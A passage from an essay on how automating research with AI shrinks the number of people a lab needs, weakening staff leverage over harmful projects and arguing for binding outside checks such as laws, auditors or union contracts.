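| Mostly people | 10,000 | $20 million |
| AI, with people directing it | 100 | $2 billion |
| AI alone | 0 | Nothing |

When the lab needs only 100 people, 20 of them could make a harmful project worth $1 billion a year unprofitable by leaving. Twenty people would also find it much easier to agree than 2,000 would. Labs already seem to value such people highly. Axios reports that companies racing to automate research are paying extraordinary sums for the few who know how to direct it, partly because they can also recruit others.

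Because these people are so few, the lab can also buy them off more easily. It could pay each of the 20 an extra $20 million a year to stay, or $400 million a year in total, and still profit from the project. It can also be more selective about whom it keeps, because an employer with fewer posts to fill can fill them with people who object less to its conduct, as in the example of the marginal worker. The 100 will have real power over the lab only if their skills are so rare that the lab cannot choose people who will obey.

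Managers who expect to need researchers less in two years may postpone whatever their staff would object to. They could also make a promise now and break it later, as Google did with its pledge on weapons. Researchers who want restraint to outlast their bargaining power would do better to use that power to win something managers can't withdraw alone, such as a law, an outside auditor with a right of access, or a binding union contract.
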